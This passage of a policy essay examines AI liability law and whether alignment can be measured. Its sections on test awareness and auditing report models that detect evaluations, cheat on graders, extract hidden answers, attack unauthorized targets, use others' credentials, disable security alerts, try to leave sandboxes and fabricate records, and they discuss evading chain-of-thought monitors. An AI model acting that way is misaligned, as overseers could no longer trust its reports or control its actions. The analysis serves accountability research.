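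A malfunction might also be weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel is. Suppose a careful developer's model and a careless developer's model each handle half of all conversations. The careful developer's model does something criminal once in every 10 million conversations, and the careless developer's does so three times. The careless developer would cause 75% of the incidents, so a jury could reasonably suspect carelessness. But if the careless developer's rate was only 1.2 in 10 million, because the known precautions don't achieve much, it would cause just 55% of them. The inference of carelessness gets weaker the less developers know about how to align a model.

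Many harmful mistakes wouldn't count as malfunctions. Software that misses a small tumor hasn't done anything like a crime, and a competent doctor might have missed it too. A model that writes malicious code for a criminal has done something harmful, but perhaps only because the criminal deceived it. If a model has hidden misalignment, no one can sue over a malfunction until the model injures someone.

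The victim must also have suffered a type of loss that negligence law covers. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging it, forcing the company to spend heavily on investigating the threat and protecting itself. Tort law generally doesn't cover that expense. Hugging Face could face the same problem if most of its losses were of this kind. Ramakrishnan would have courts recognize a new duty in such cases and define it using the federal law against hacking.

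Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would remove more of the technical dispute than the malfunction doctrine does. If courts applied it to AI, a developer whose model defrauded someone would have to pay even if it had been careful, whereas under the malfunction doctrine it could defend itself by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care. Strict product liability would remove less of the dispute, because the plaintiff would still have to prove a defect, which may bring back the argument over a safer design.

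Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it lets courts consider benefits to the public. Like van der Merwe and colleagues, he worries that strict liability would discourage useful products, such as a model that finds security flaws and protects many more people than criminals use it to harm.

But he doesn't think better negligence rules would be enough. In 2024, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed government rules might be premature. By 2026, he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that frontier AI urgently needed regulation before harm occurred, with tort law as a backstop.

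### What legislatures have written so far

Legislators could settle some of these questions in advance, but most of the main laws and bills still don't specify how safe a model must be. The table compares how a developer would be judged under each.

| Law or bill | Status | How it would judge a developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Whether it took reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm |
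| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whether it published and followed its own safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, effective January 2027 | Whether it followed its own written safety plans |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Introduced in September 2025 | By product liability rules, such as those on defective design |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Introduced in October 2026 | Whether it designed an AI agent recklessly |
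| CLAIM Act (US House) | Draft announced in October 2026 | Not yet clear, but outsiders could sue more easily |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposed in 2022, abandoned in 2025 | Whether it breached a duty of care under EU or national law |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Due in national law by December 9, 2026 | Whether its product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect |

SB 1047 would have come closest to writing the negligence standard for frontier AI into a statute. Developers of the largest models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Even this bill relied partly on custom, because a court would have considered how a developer's safety plan compared with other developers' plans, as well as the plan's quality and whether the developer had followed it.

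Its successor, SB 53, leaves out the general duty of care. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. These are mostly process requirements, and a developer can limit its obligations by promising less in its framework. But plaintiffs in ordinary negligence cases could use the published frameworks to show that a developer had omitted a precaution its rivals used.

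SB 53 and the RAISE Act use a comparison much like Ramakrishnan's. The risks they cover include a model doing something, without meaningful human oversight, that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Another California law, AB 316, bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously, but the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of her case.

The federal bills try more directly to hold developers liable. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue over defective designs or inadequate warnings. That would settle whether software is a product for claims under the act, but courts would presumably still have to decide whether a safer alternative was available.

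The AI Agent Accountability Act would be harder to use. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the act as covering hacking incidents. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that Senator Hawley planned to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so a developer that never looked for the risk might escape liability. At a Senate hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm warned that the need to prove intent could limit criminal hacking laws, which Congress wrote for human defendants. He urged strict liability instead.

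Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That could help a victim like Hugging Face, depending on what it would have to prove. Any of the three federal proposals that doesn't pass by early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, including AI, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Victims don't have to prove carelessness. If an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use causes the damage, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This presumption is probably the closest legislation comes to Ramakrishnan's doctrine, though it applies to strict liability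 rather than negligence.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face. It also applies only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have made negligence easier to prove in other cases, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. Those claims now depend on each member state's law.

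The revised directive also lets a company escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A developer might therefore owe nothing for a misaligned model if no existing test could have revealed the misalignment, except in a country that has removed this defense.

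## Can alignment be measured well enough for incentives to improve it?

If a developer can escape liability because no existing test could have revealed its model's misalignment, it has little reason to invent such a test. Once the test existed, the developer could no longer use that defense for its next model. Rewarding developers for the aspects of alignment that courts, insurers and customers can measure may even lead them to neglect the rest.

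### Paying for test scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a school that pays teachers according to their students' test scores. This gives teachers a reason to spend more time on the basic skills tested. If they take that time from lessons on creative thinking, which the tests don't cover, students may be worse off overall, and the school might do better to pay a fixed salary.

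How much the school should reward test scores depends on how far the two kinds of teaching compete for the teachers' time. If luck doesn't affect the scores, the model's formula for the best reward comes down to:

reward = B<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>2</sub> × s

B<sub>1</sub> is the value of an extra hour spent on basic skills, and B<sub>2</sub> is the value of an extra hour spent on creative thinking. The last term, s, is the number of hours of creative teaching that the school loses for each extra hour on basic skills. If, to use invented values, B<sub>1</sub> is $30, B<sub>2</sub> is $50 and s is half an hour, the best reward is $5 an hour. If s is 36 minutes or more, the school shouldn't reward test scores at all. But if each extra hour on basic skills led teachers to spend half an hour more on creative thinking, the best reward would be $55, which is more than the $30 that the hour on basic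 skills is worth by itself.

An AI developer's safety budget could work the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dollar spent on visible failures, such as fabricated legal citations, prevents $3 of harm that courts would otherwise make the developer pay for in full. A dollar spent on hidden misalignment prevents $5 of harm, but courts would charge the developer for only 10% of it, because they can't trace some of it and the developer couldn't pay for the worst of it. The developer saves $3 by spending the dollar on visible failures and $0.50 by spending it on hidden misalignment, so it spends everything on visible failures.

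With a budget of $100 million, the developer prevents $300 million of harm. If it had faced no liability and split the budget evenly because its researchers cared about both problems, it would have prevented $400 million, so liability makes the public less safe in this example. The developer would prefer to work on the hidden harm only if courts charged it for more than 60% of that harm.

This result depends on two assumptions. One is that the budget is fixed. Liability gives the developer a reason to spend more on safety, and if the budget rose above $133 million, the public would be better off even if all of it went to visible failures. With an unlimited budget, the developer would fund every project that saved it more than the project cost. Work on visible failures would then no longer reduce funding for work on hidden misalignment, but the developer still wouldn't spend a dollar on hidden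 misalignment if that saved it only 50 cents. Experienced alignment researchers and time before a release are probably tighter limits than money, though.

The other assumption is that the developer was already doing some work on hidden misalignment voluntarily. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, as teachers who enjoy teaching do. That may describe a developer with a large alignment team, but a careless developer that ignored hidden misalignment has no such work to cut. Liability would improve how it handles visible failures, and it would go on ignoring hidden misalignment as before. So the claim that liability does more harm than good applies mainly to developers that already work on hidden misalignment, and these are the developers that least need liability.

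### Work that serves both purposes

Some safety work reduces both kinds of harm, so liability can encourage progress on hidden misalignment without anyone measuring it. The table lists other ways to spend a dollar.

| Use of a dollar | Visible harm prevented | Hidden harm prevented | Total | Developer saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing visible failures one by one | $3.00 | $0 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
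| Research on hidden misalignment | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Monitoring aimed at visible failures | $3.20 | $2.00 | $5.20 | $3.40 |
| Monitoring aimed at hidden misalignment | $2.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 | $2.40 |
| Training that teaches the model to avoid getting caught | $3.50 | −$2.00 | $1.50 | $3.30 |

The developer chooses the monitoring aimed at visible failures, which also gives the public $2 of protection from hidden misalignment. But it passes over the monitoring that would prevent the most total harm, because too little of that harm would lead to a court case.

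OpenAI began this kind of monitoring when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It checks for signs of misalignment in all of the model's tool use for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. Such checks can stop an ordinary break-in, and they might also expose a misaligned model that had behaved well in every test.

The last row is the most worrying. A developer that trains a model on cases where a monitor caught it misbehaving hopes to teach it to behave, but the model might instead learn what the monitor looks for. There would be fewer visible failures either way, and the developer might not know which lesson the model had learned. If better monitoring weren't available, the developer in the table would choose this training over honest repairs, because the training saves $3.30 and honest repairs save $3.

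### Models that recognize a test

Courts and insurers could charge for more of the hidden harm if someone could measure misalignment before it hurt anyone. The obvious way to measure it is to give a model many chances to misbehave and count how often it does, but this works poorly if the model can tell it is being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and real conversations, and asked which were tests. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were each better at this than the same company's older models. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise, and the study didn't measure whether models changed their behavior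 when they recognized a test.

Studies of whether models behave differently when they are tested or watched have had mixed results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same after mentioning that they are in a test. But Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and their colleagues gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. According to Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, the models followed the rule more often when given a cue that someone might be monitoring them. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

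In November 2026, OpenAI made perhaps the most useful comparison, because it could look at real use. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, then looked at similar situations in anonymized records from Codex, the company's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

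One explanation is that the models misidentified the test's purpose. In 57% to 84% of the test runs, they wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, perhaps because they treated the warnings as a trick.

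A plaintiff could therefore use a test to make a model look more dangerous than it is, just as a developer could use one to make it look safer. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. This is encouraging for accountability, because an insurer that can rank developers can reward the more careful ones, even if it can't tell exactly how dangerous each model is. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI compared six of its own models on one kind of behavior and could only roughly match the tests to real cases.

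Results from a newer model suggest that even rankings could become unreliable. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

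Fable 5.2 also cheated only about a third as often as the next-best model, Opus 5.5, on a larger set of such traps. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice tentatively concluded that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. An insurer that relied on the traps would have given Fable 5.2 a large discount, possibly for little more than recognizing traps better. The experiments took only a couple of days, so other researchers would need to repeat them before anyone relied heavily on the result.

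*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of an Anthropic model because the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated. That was probably the right decision, but a court or an insurer in the same position would still have to reach a conclusion.

### When fewer failures are a bad sign

Misbehavior can also spoil measurements of a model's abilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

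| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. They are estimates of the model's capabilities, not its alignment, but accountability may depend on both. Under Weil's insurance proposal, for example, the required cover depends on a model's capabilities. Here, the capability estimate would vary more than twentyfold depending on how someone scored the cheating.

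METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this suggests the company would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR thinks it might become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. This complicates any accountability regime, because liability and insurance reward a drop in visible misbehavior.

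Astra, the next major model, misbehaved less. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would attack something outside its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none.

But Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's documentation for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well this works, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast reports that when Astra reasoned at length, the testing company Apollo Research found signs in 41% of samples that the model had detected it was being tested.

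These results are less alarming than they might appear. OpenAI says that Astra evaded the monitors mainly in tests where it was instructed to, and that OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in the model's reasoning. According to Forkast, monitors that look only at a model's actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may therefore be better aligned. But we would expect roughly the same scores from a model that had only become better at passing tests, and a jury would have no reliable way to tell whether a model was better aligned or just better at tests.

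Readable reasoning also matters after an accident. A critic of OpenAI's design choices told Fortune (2026) that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could learn what had happened at Hugging Face. Future victims would need similar records to show why a model attacked them. A developer that expects to be sued might not mind if those records became harder to read, although OpenAI says keeping them useful for monitoring is a core research goal.

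### Better ways to look

Auditing has improved. OpenAI now gives AI agents a lot of computing power to try to provoke other models into misbehaving. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were slowing them down, tried to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and made up records without telling the user. Fixed tests can miss faults like these because someone has to think of each fault in advance.

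HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* notes that an audit of this kind can show that a model is capable of a behavior, but not how often the behavior occurs in real use. A plaintiff could use the result to argue that the developer should have foreseen the danger. But an insurer setting a premium also needs to know whether a fault will occur once in a thousand tasks or once in a billion.

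Developers also watch models at work, during training and afterwards. This is less artificial than testing them, but someone still has to interpret what they do. In one case inside OpenAI, an agent turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Infobae reports that the agent had apparently interpreted the instruction as covering the alerts, though its action looked like an attempt to escape monitoring. A simple count of incidents would include this one alongside deliberate deception, with no distinction between them.

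Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can sometimes get around its awareness of tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. The result is promising, but Hua and colleagues could check whether the method had worked because they had trained the behavior into the model. A developer who looked for unknown misalignment and found none couldn't be sure that the model was safe.

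Current methods can roughly compare models on known faults and find some new ones. They can't yet show that a model has no hidden misalignment, which a developer would have to prove to earn a reward for removing it.

### The cost of knowing

Better methods only help if developers want to use them, and developers have a reason not to if they fear creating evidence for plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan accepts that a developer can cite its investigations as proof of reasonable care. But the records may also show that the developer knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. In a summary for the American Law Institute's website The ALI Adviser, he calls liability "actively perverse" in certain important respects.

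Suppose a developer's model has a flaw with a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm (these figures are invented). If the developer never looks for the flaw and harm occurs, victims have a 40% chance of proving their case, so the developer expects to pay 10% × 40% × $1 billion, or $40 million. If it looks, it finds the flaw but can only halve the risk. If harm still occurs, the developer's records raise the victims' chance of winning to 80% and add $500 million in punitive damages. The developer then expects to pay 5% × 80% × $1.5 billion, or $60 million. Investigating therefore makes the public safer but raises the developer's expected liability by $20 million, before counting the cost of the work.

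If a better repair could cut the risk to 1%, the developer would expect to pay only $12 million and would be better off investigating. In this example, investigating saves the developer money (ignoring the cost of the investigation) if the repair removes more than two-thirds of the risk. The deterrent to investigating is therefore strongest for problems that nobody knows how to fix properly, such as hidden misalignment.

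Makers of toxic chemicals have faced similar incentives for decades. Ramakrishnan thinks these incentives matter more for AI, for two reasons. In many other dangerous industries, a regulator can require companies to test their products and report the risks, but AI developers face no comparable regime. The public also depends on developers, who have most of the expertise, to discover the risks.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem. A victim wouldn't have to show what the developer knew, but evidence of recklessness would still allow punitive damages and might lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Developers would also have more reason to avoid evidence that their model caused the harm, since causation would be most of what a victim had to prove.

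His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download. If a criminal uses the published version in a cyberattack, victims may never be able to show which model it was. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that identifies the criminal and implicates the developer. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give the developer an incentive to publish, which is the riskier choice. But only negligence also gives it a reason to hesitate, because a jury might decide that publishing the model was careless.

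This argument may underestimate how useful tests are to defendants. When the Raine family sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, the company answered that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, according to court papers that Ramakrishnan cites. A developer with no tests to show would look bad to a jury. But this gives developers a reason to run tests that the model will probably pass, and little reason to search more openly for problems. OpenAI was still publishing embarrassing results from its audits in December 2026, despite the lawsuits against it, so the deterrent is clearly not overwhelming.

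### Protecting developers that look

A legislature could make test results privileged, so that plaintiffs couldn't use them in court. Under a similar American law, hospitals can share certain analyses of their own mistakes with safety organizations without having to give them to patients' lawyers. The table shows what the developer in the example would expect to pay with a privilege and under an alternative Ramakrishnan suggests, in which developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate.

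| Rule | Developer doesn't look | Developer looks and halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $40 million | $60 million |
| Privilege for test results | $40 million | $20 million |
| Double damages for failing to investigate | $80 million | $60 million |

Both remedies give developers a reason to look for flaws, but a privilege would make some victims lose cases they deserved to win. It could also let a developer find a dangerous flaw, release the model anyway and keep the proof from the jury. A narrower privilege could cover the tests but not the decision to release, or could apply only if the developer promptly reported what it found to a regulator. Similarly, the hospital rules don't let a hospital hide the patient's original medical records.

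Extra damages would preserve the evidence, and Ramakrishnan suggests several versions. A developer that lost a case could owe more if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or if it hadn't hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to hire them. But a court would have to decide whether an investigation had been good enough, which would be difficult if a model fooled careful and lazy investigators equally, because their reports might look much the same.

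Ramakrishnan thinks these ideas are worth considering but doubts they can fully offset the incentives that liability creates. This doubt is one of his main reasons for also wanting regulation, with independent parties checking that developers investigate their risks.

### Does liability need a measure of alignment?

Supporters of strict liability can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a court applying it looks only at the harm and its cause, so there is no test for a model to cheat on. If a model defrauds someone, the developer pays, whatever the model scored on tests.

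Counting claims works well for harm that happens often and that victims can trace. A chatbot that commits fraud once in every 10 million conversations, and has 100 million conversations a week, would commit about ten frauds a week. If new training halved the rate, the developer would see about 40 frauds over eight weeks instead of 80, a difference too large to explain by chance. The developer could therefore find out which training worked without knowing why it worked.

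A catastrophe provides no such feedback. If each release had a 0.1% chance of causing one, a developer that released ten models a year would wait a century on average for the first. By then, it would have made most of its training decisions without learning anything from the damages it might have to pay. It would have to predict which methods reduced the risk, which requires some way to measure misalignment. Under strict liability, the developer therefore has to solve the measurement problem instead of the court.

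Making developers responsible for measuring alignment has real advantages. A developer can examine the inside of its model and its records of real use, and it can act on a suspicion that it could never prove to a jury. Strict liability gives the company a reason to listen when an engineer has such a suspicion. But developers also struggle to measure alignment. OpenAI says that it can't test a model in every situation and has to rely on proxies. A developer that trusts a misleading test will spend its money on the wrong thing, however much it wants to avoid paying for a disaster.

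### The same problem for technical requirements

Weil's side can also reply that a regulator would have no better measure than a court. That is largely true of rules that prescribe a result, such as a ban on releasing any model that attacks something outside its authorized target in more than 1% of test cases. This rule could have done some good, because GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed it without its safeguards and Astra would have passed. But it would also give developers a strong reason to train for the test, so the teachers' problem arises whether a developer stands to lose money in court or permission to release its model.

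The rule would also go out of date. OpenAI warns that newer models may easily distinguish a test from real use even if earlier models could not. A regulator would have to keep writing new tests and keep them secret. Each new test would also need to be checked against real use, which only the developer can observe in detail.

Rules that require or forbid a method are different, because an inspector can check compliance without measuring alignment. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that restrictions can substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. An employer that can't tell how well an office worker is doing may pay a fixed wage and forbid outside business during office hours. A government could similarly forbid developers from connecting agents to the open internet during risky tests, or from training models in ways that discourage them from revealing bad intentions in their reasoning.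 METR credits OpenAI with voluntarily avoiding that kind of training.

Even if a regulator knew which methods to forbid, developers could sometimes get around the rules. For example, a developer could leave a model's written reasoning alone but design the model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several experts told Fortune they feared Astra's design would make this more common across the industry.

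Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that rewards for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the others. A government could leave visible failures to liability and require developers to reserve part of their safety budget for hidden misalignment. In the earlier example, reserving half of the $100 million would raise the harm prevented from $300 million to $400 million. An accountant could check that the developer had spent the money, but only an expert could judge whether it had gone to serious research or to ordinary product testing under another name.

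## Can outside verifiers turn accountability into a measurable standard?

Governments may struggle to hire experts who can judge a developer's safety work, so some scholars propose licensing private organizations to judge it. The government would set the outcome it wants, the private organizations would design the tests, and developers that passed would usually get some protection from lawsuits. Officials wouldn't have to write technical requirements, but developers would still have to meet a standard before anyone was hurt.

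### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed one version of this idea in a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets". The government would license several private regulators and hold them accountable for safety. Every developer would have to pay one of them for oversight, but could choose which one and switch later. The private regulators would write the detailed rules, monitor developers and penalize violations. Hadfield and Clark hoped competition would make the regulators cheaper and more inventive, perhaps by using AI to monitor AI.

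Suppose a government decided that AI agents should cause no more than one serious break-in per million tasks (an invented figure). One private regulator might require stronger sandboxes, while another might run its own monitoring software on every agent. If the second regulator's clients kept exceeding the limit, the government could withdraw that regulator's license without knowing why its method had failed.

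The government can hold outside regulators to a measurable standard only for harms it can count, such as break-ins. It can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, so it would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which is the task it wanted to hand over.

### Ball's exchange

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary version. Dean Ball was then a fellow at the Mercatus Center and at Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes private certifiers.

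Under his plan, a legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer can apply to the body of its choice, which certifies the developer if it meets the standards and then audits it once a year. In return, nobody can sue a certified developer in tort for harm that other people do by misusing its models.

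The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body can also withdraw it if the developer stops complying. The commission regularly audits the private bodies and can revoke a body's license for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations. Later bills call these bodies independent verification organizations, or verifiers for short.

Ball offers protection from misuse claims partly because he thinks courts handle them badly. Someone defrauded over the telephone can't sue the phone company, and he expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. He also worries that juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, and that plaintiffs would sue whoever had the most money. One of his examples is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on Anthropic's models. If a business used Manus in a way that harmed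 someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it was barely at fault.

The comparison with telephones is only partly convincing, because a developer decides how readily its model refuses to help a criminal, whereas a phone company doesn't design its phones to recognize and refuse fraudulent calls. Ball also points out that many industries with this protection are heavily regulated.

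Ball would keep developers liable if a model escaped from their own test environment and harmed outsiders, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI under his plan. A harder case is an agent that hacks into a bank while doing an innocent task for a customer. The protection shouldn't apply, because nobody misused the agent. But the developer might argue that the customer's instructions were careless enough to count as misuse.

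Certification would therefore protect developers mainly from claims over misuse, not misalignment. A verifier could still require alignment work, which Ball includes among the safeguards he wants to encourage. The developer would then do that work to keep its protection against misuse claims.

### When a verifier is too lenient

Developers who can choose their verifier may choose the most lenient one. Ball's main safeguard is that developers lose their protection if their verifier loses its license. In his example, Companies A and B both use a lenient verifier, and B's model causes major harm. The commission revokes the verifier's license, so A loses its protection too. That risk gives A a reason to avoid the lenient verifier from the start.

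The strength of that reason depends on how often the commission revokes licenses and how quickly developers can find another verifier. Suppose protection is worth $40 million a year to A, and a strict verifier would cost it $10 million a year more than a lenient one (invented figures). If a revocation would leave A without protection for a year, the strict verifier is worth the extra cost only when the lenient one has more than a 25% chance of losing its license each year. If A could get a new certificate in three months, it would lose only $10 million worth of protection, so the strict verifier would never be cheaper.

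The commission might also hesitate to revoke a verifier's license. There are only a few frontier developers, so if most of them used the same verifier, revoking its license would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. The commission would also first have to notice that the verifier was too lenient. It could learn this from a disaster or from an audit that found violations the verifier had ignored, but hidden misalignment might not cause a disaster or show up in an audit.

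### California's two laws

California's SB 813 began as a more generous version of Ball's exchange. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill let the attorney general designate private certifiers. A certified model's developers and deployers would have had a defense to any claim for injury or property damage, except where the defendant's misconduct was intentional. Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers.

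The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover damages from either the company or the software's developer. According to the analysis, developers would do just enough to stay certified, and deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers.

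The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed the presumption too. They also dropped a plan for a state commission to develop the standards auditors would use.

On September 9, 2026, the governor signed what remained of the bill. The final text, available on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating verifiers. Applicants must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use. The agency must consider existing standards and whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, and develop procedures for suspending verifiers that fall short.

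The verifiers are supposed to be able to assess the models' risks, not only the developer's paperwork. But the law sets no maximum level of risk for a model, and nobody has to hire a verifier. Two verifiers could also measure different things. If one reported that a model tried to escape in 2% of trials and another gave a rival model 85 out of 100 for safety, a jury couldn't tell which model was safer.

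The legal benefit is small. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts could probably have considered such an audit anyway. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, told the committee in 2025 that companies can already cite compliance with meaningful outside standards as evidence of care. The law could still matter in court if it leads verifiers to publish good tests, because plaintiffs could then ask why a developer hadn't used them.

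On the same day, the governor signed AB 1405, which regulates the people who audit whether companies comply with state AI laws. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors will be able to sell these audits from January 2029. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register or refer them to the attorney general.

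An auditor can't negotiate for a job with a client while auditing it. An early version of the law would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law mentions a restriction only during the audit. SB 813 defines these audits as examinations of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with the law. An audit could therefore show that a developer had followed its procedures without showing how its model behaves.

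### Connecticut, Illinois and the White House

Connecticut has kept more of the original exchange. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes a multi-year pilot program created by a law passed in the spring. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court without shielding them entirely. The pilot could provide the first real evidence of how juries treat a certificate, though a serious lawsuit may not arise while it lasts. If the pilot follows the usual model, the verifiers will write their own tests.

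Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require yearly third-party audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The developer writes most of the standard itself. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes the law as requiring each large developer to publish a framework covering subjects such as catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the internal use of its models. The auditor then checks the developer's compliance. This is better than trusting the developer's own account, because an outsider could discover that a promised test never took place. But, as under California's SB 53, a developer can make compliance easier by promising less.

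The federal government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so it doesn't protect the companies from lawsuits or set a legal penalty for ignoring it.

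The table compares the main exchanges, including an Illinois bill that would have asked for less than any of the others.

| Plan | Who writes the standard? | What does an outsider check? | What does the developer get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Each private verifier | The developer's practices and models | Protection from tort claims over misuse |
| SB 813 as first proposed | Each private certifier | The developer's care and its models | A defense to nearly all injury and damage claims |
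| SB 813 as enacted | Verifiers propose methods to a state agency | The risks of a model, if the developer asks | An audit that a court may consider |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly the developer | Compliance, including with its own framework | Nothing in exchange, since audits are compulsory |
| Illinois SB 3444 | The developer | Nothing | Protection from claims over the worst harms |

### Protection for publishing a report

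Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), the bill would have exempted developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", such as mass deaths and injuries, if they had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. BillTrack50 notes that a developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

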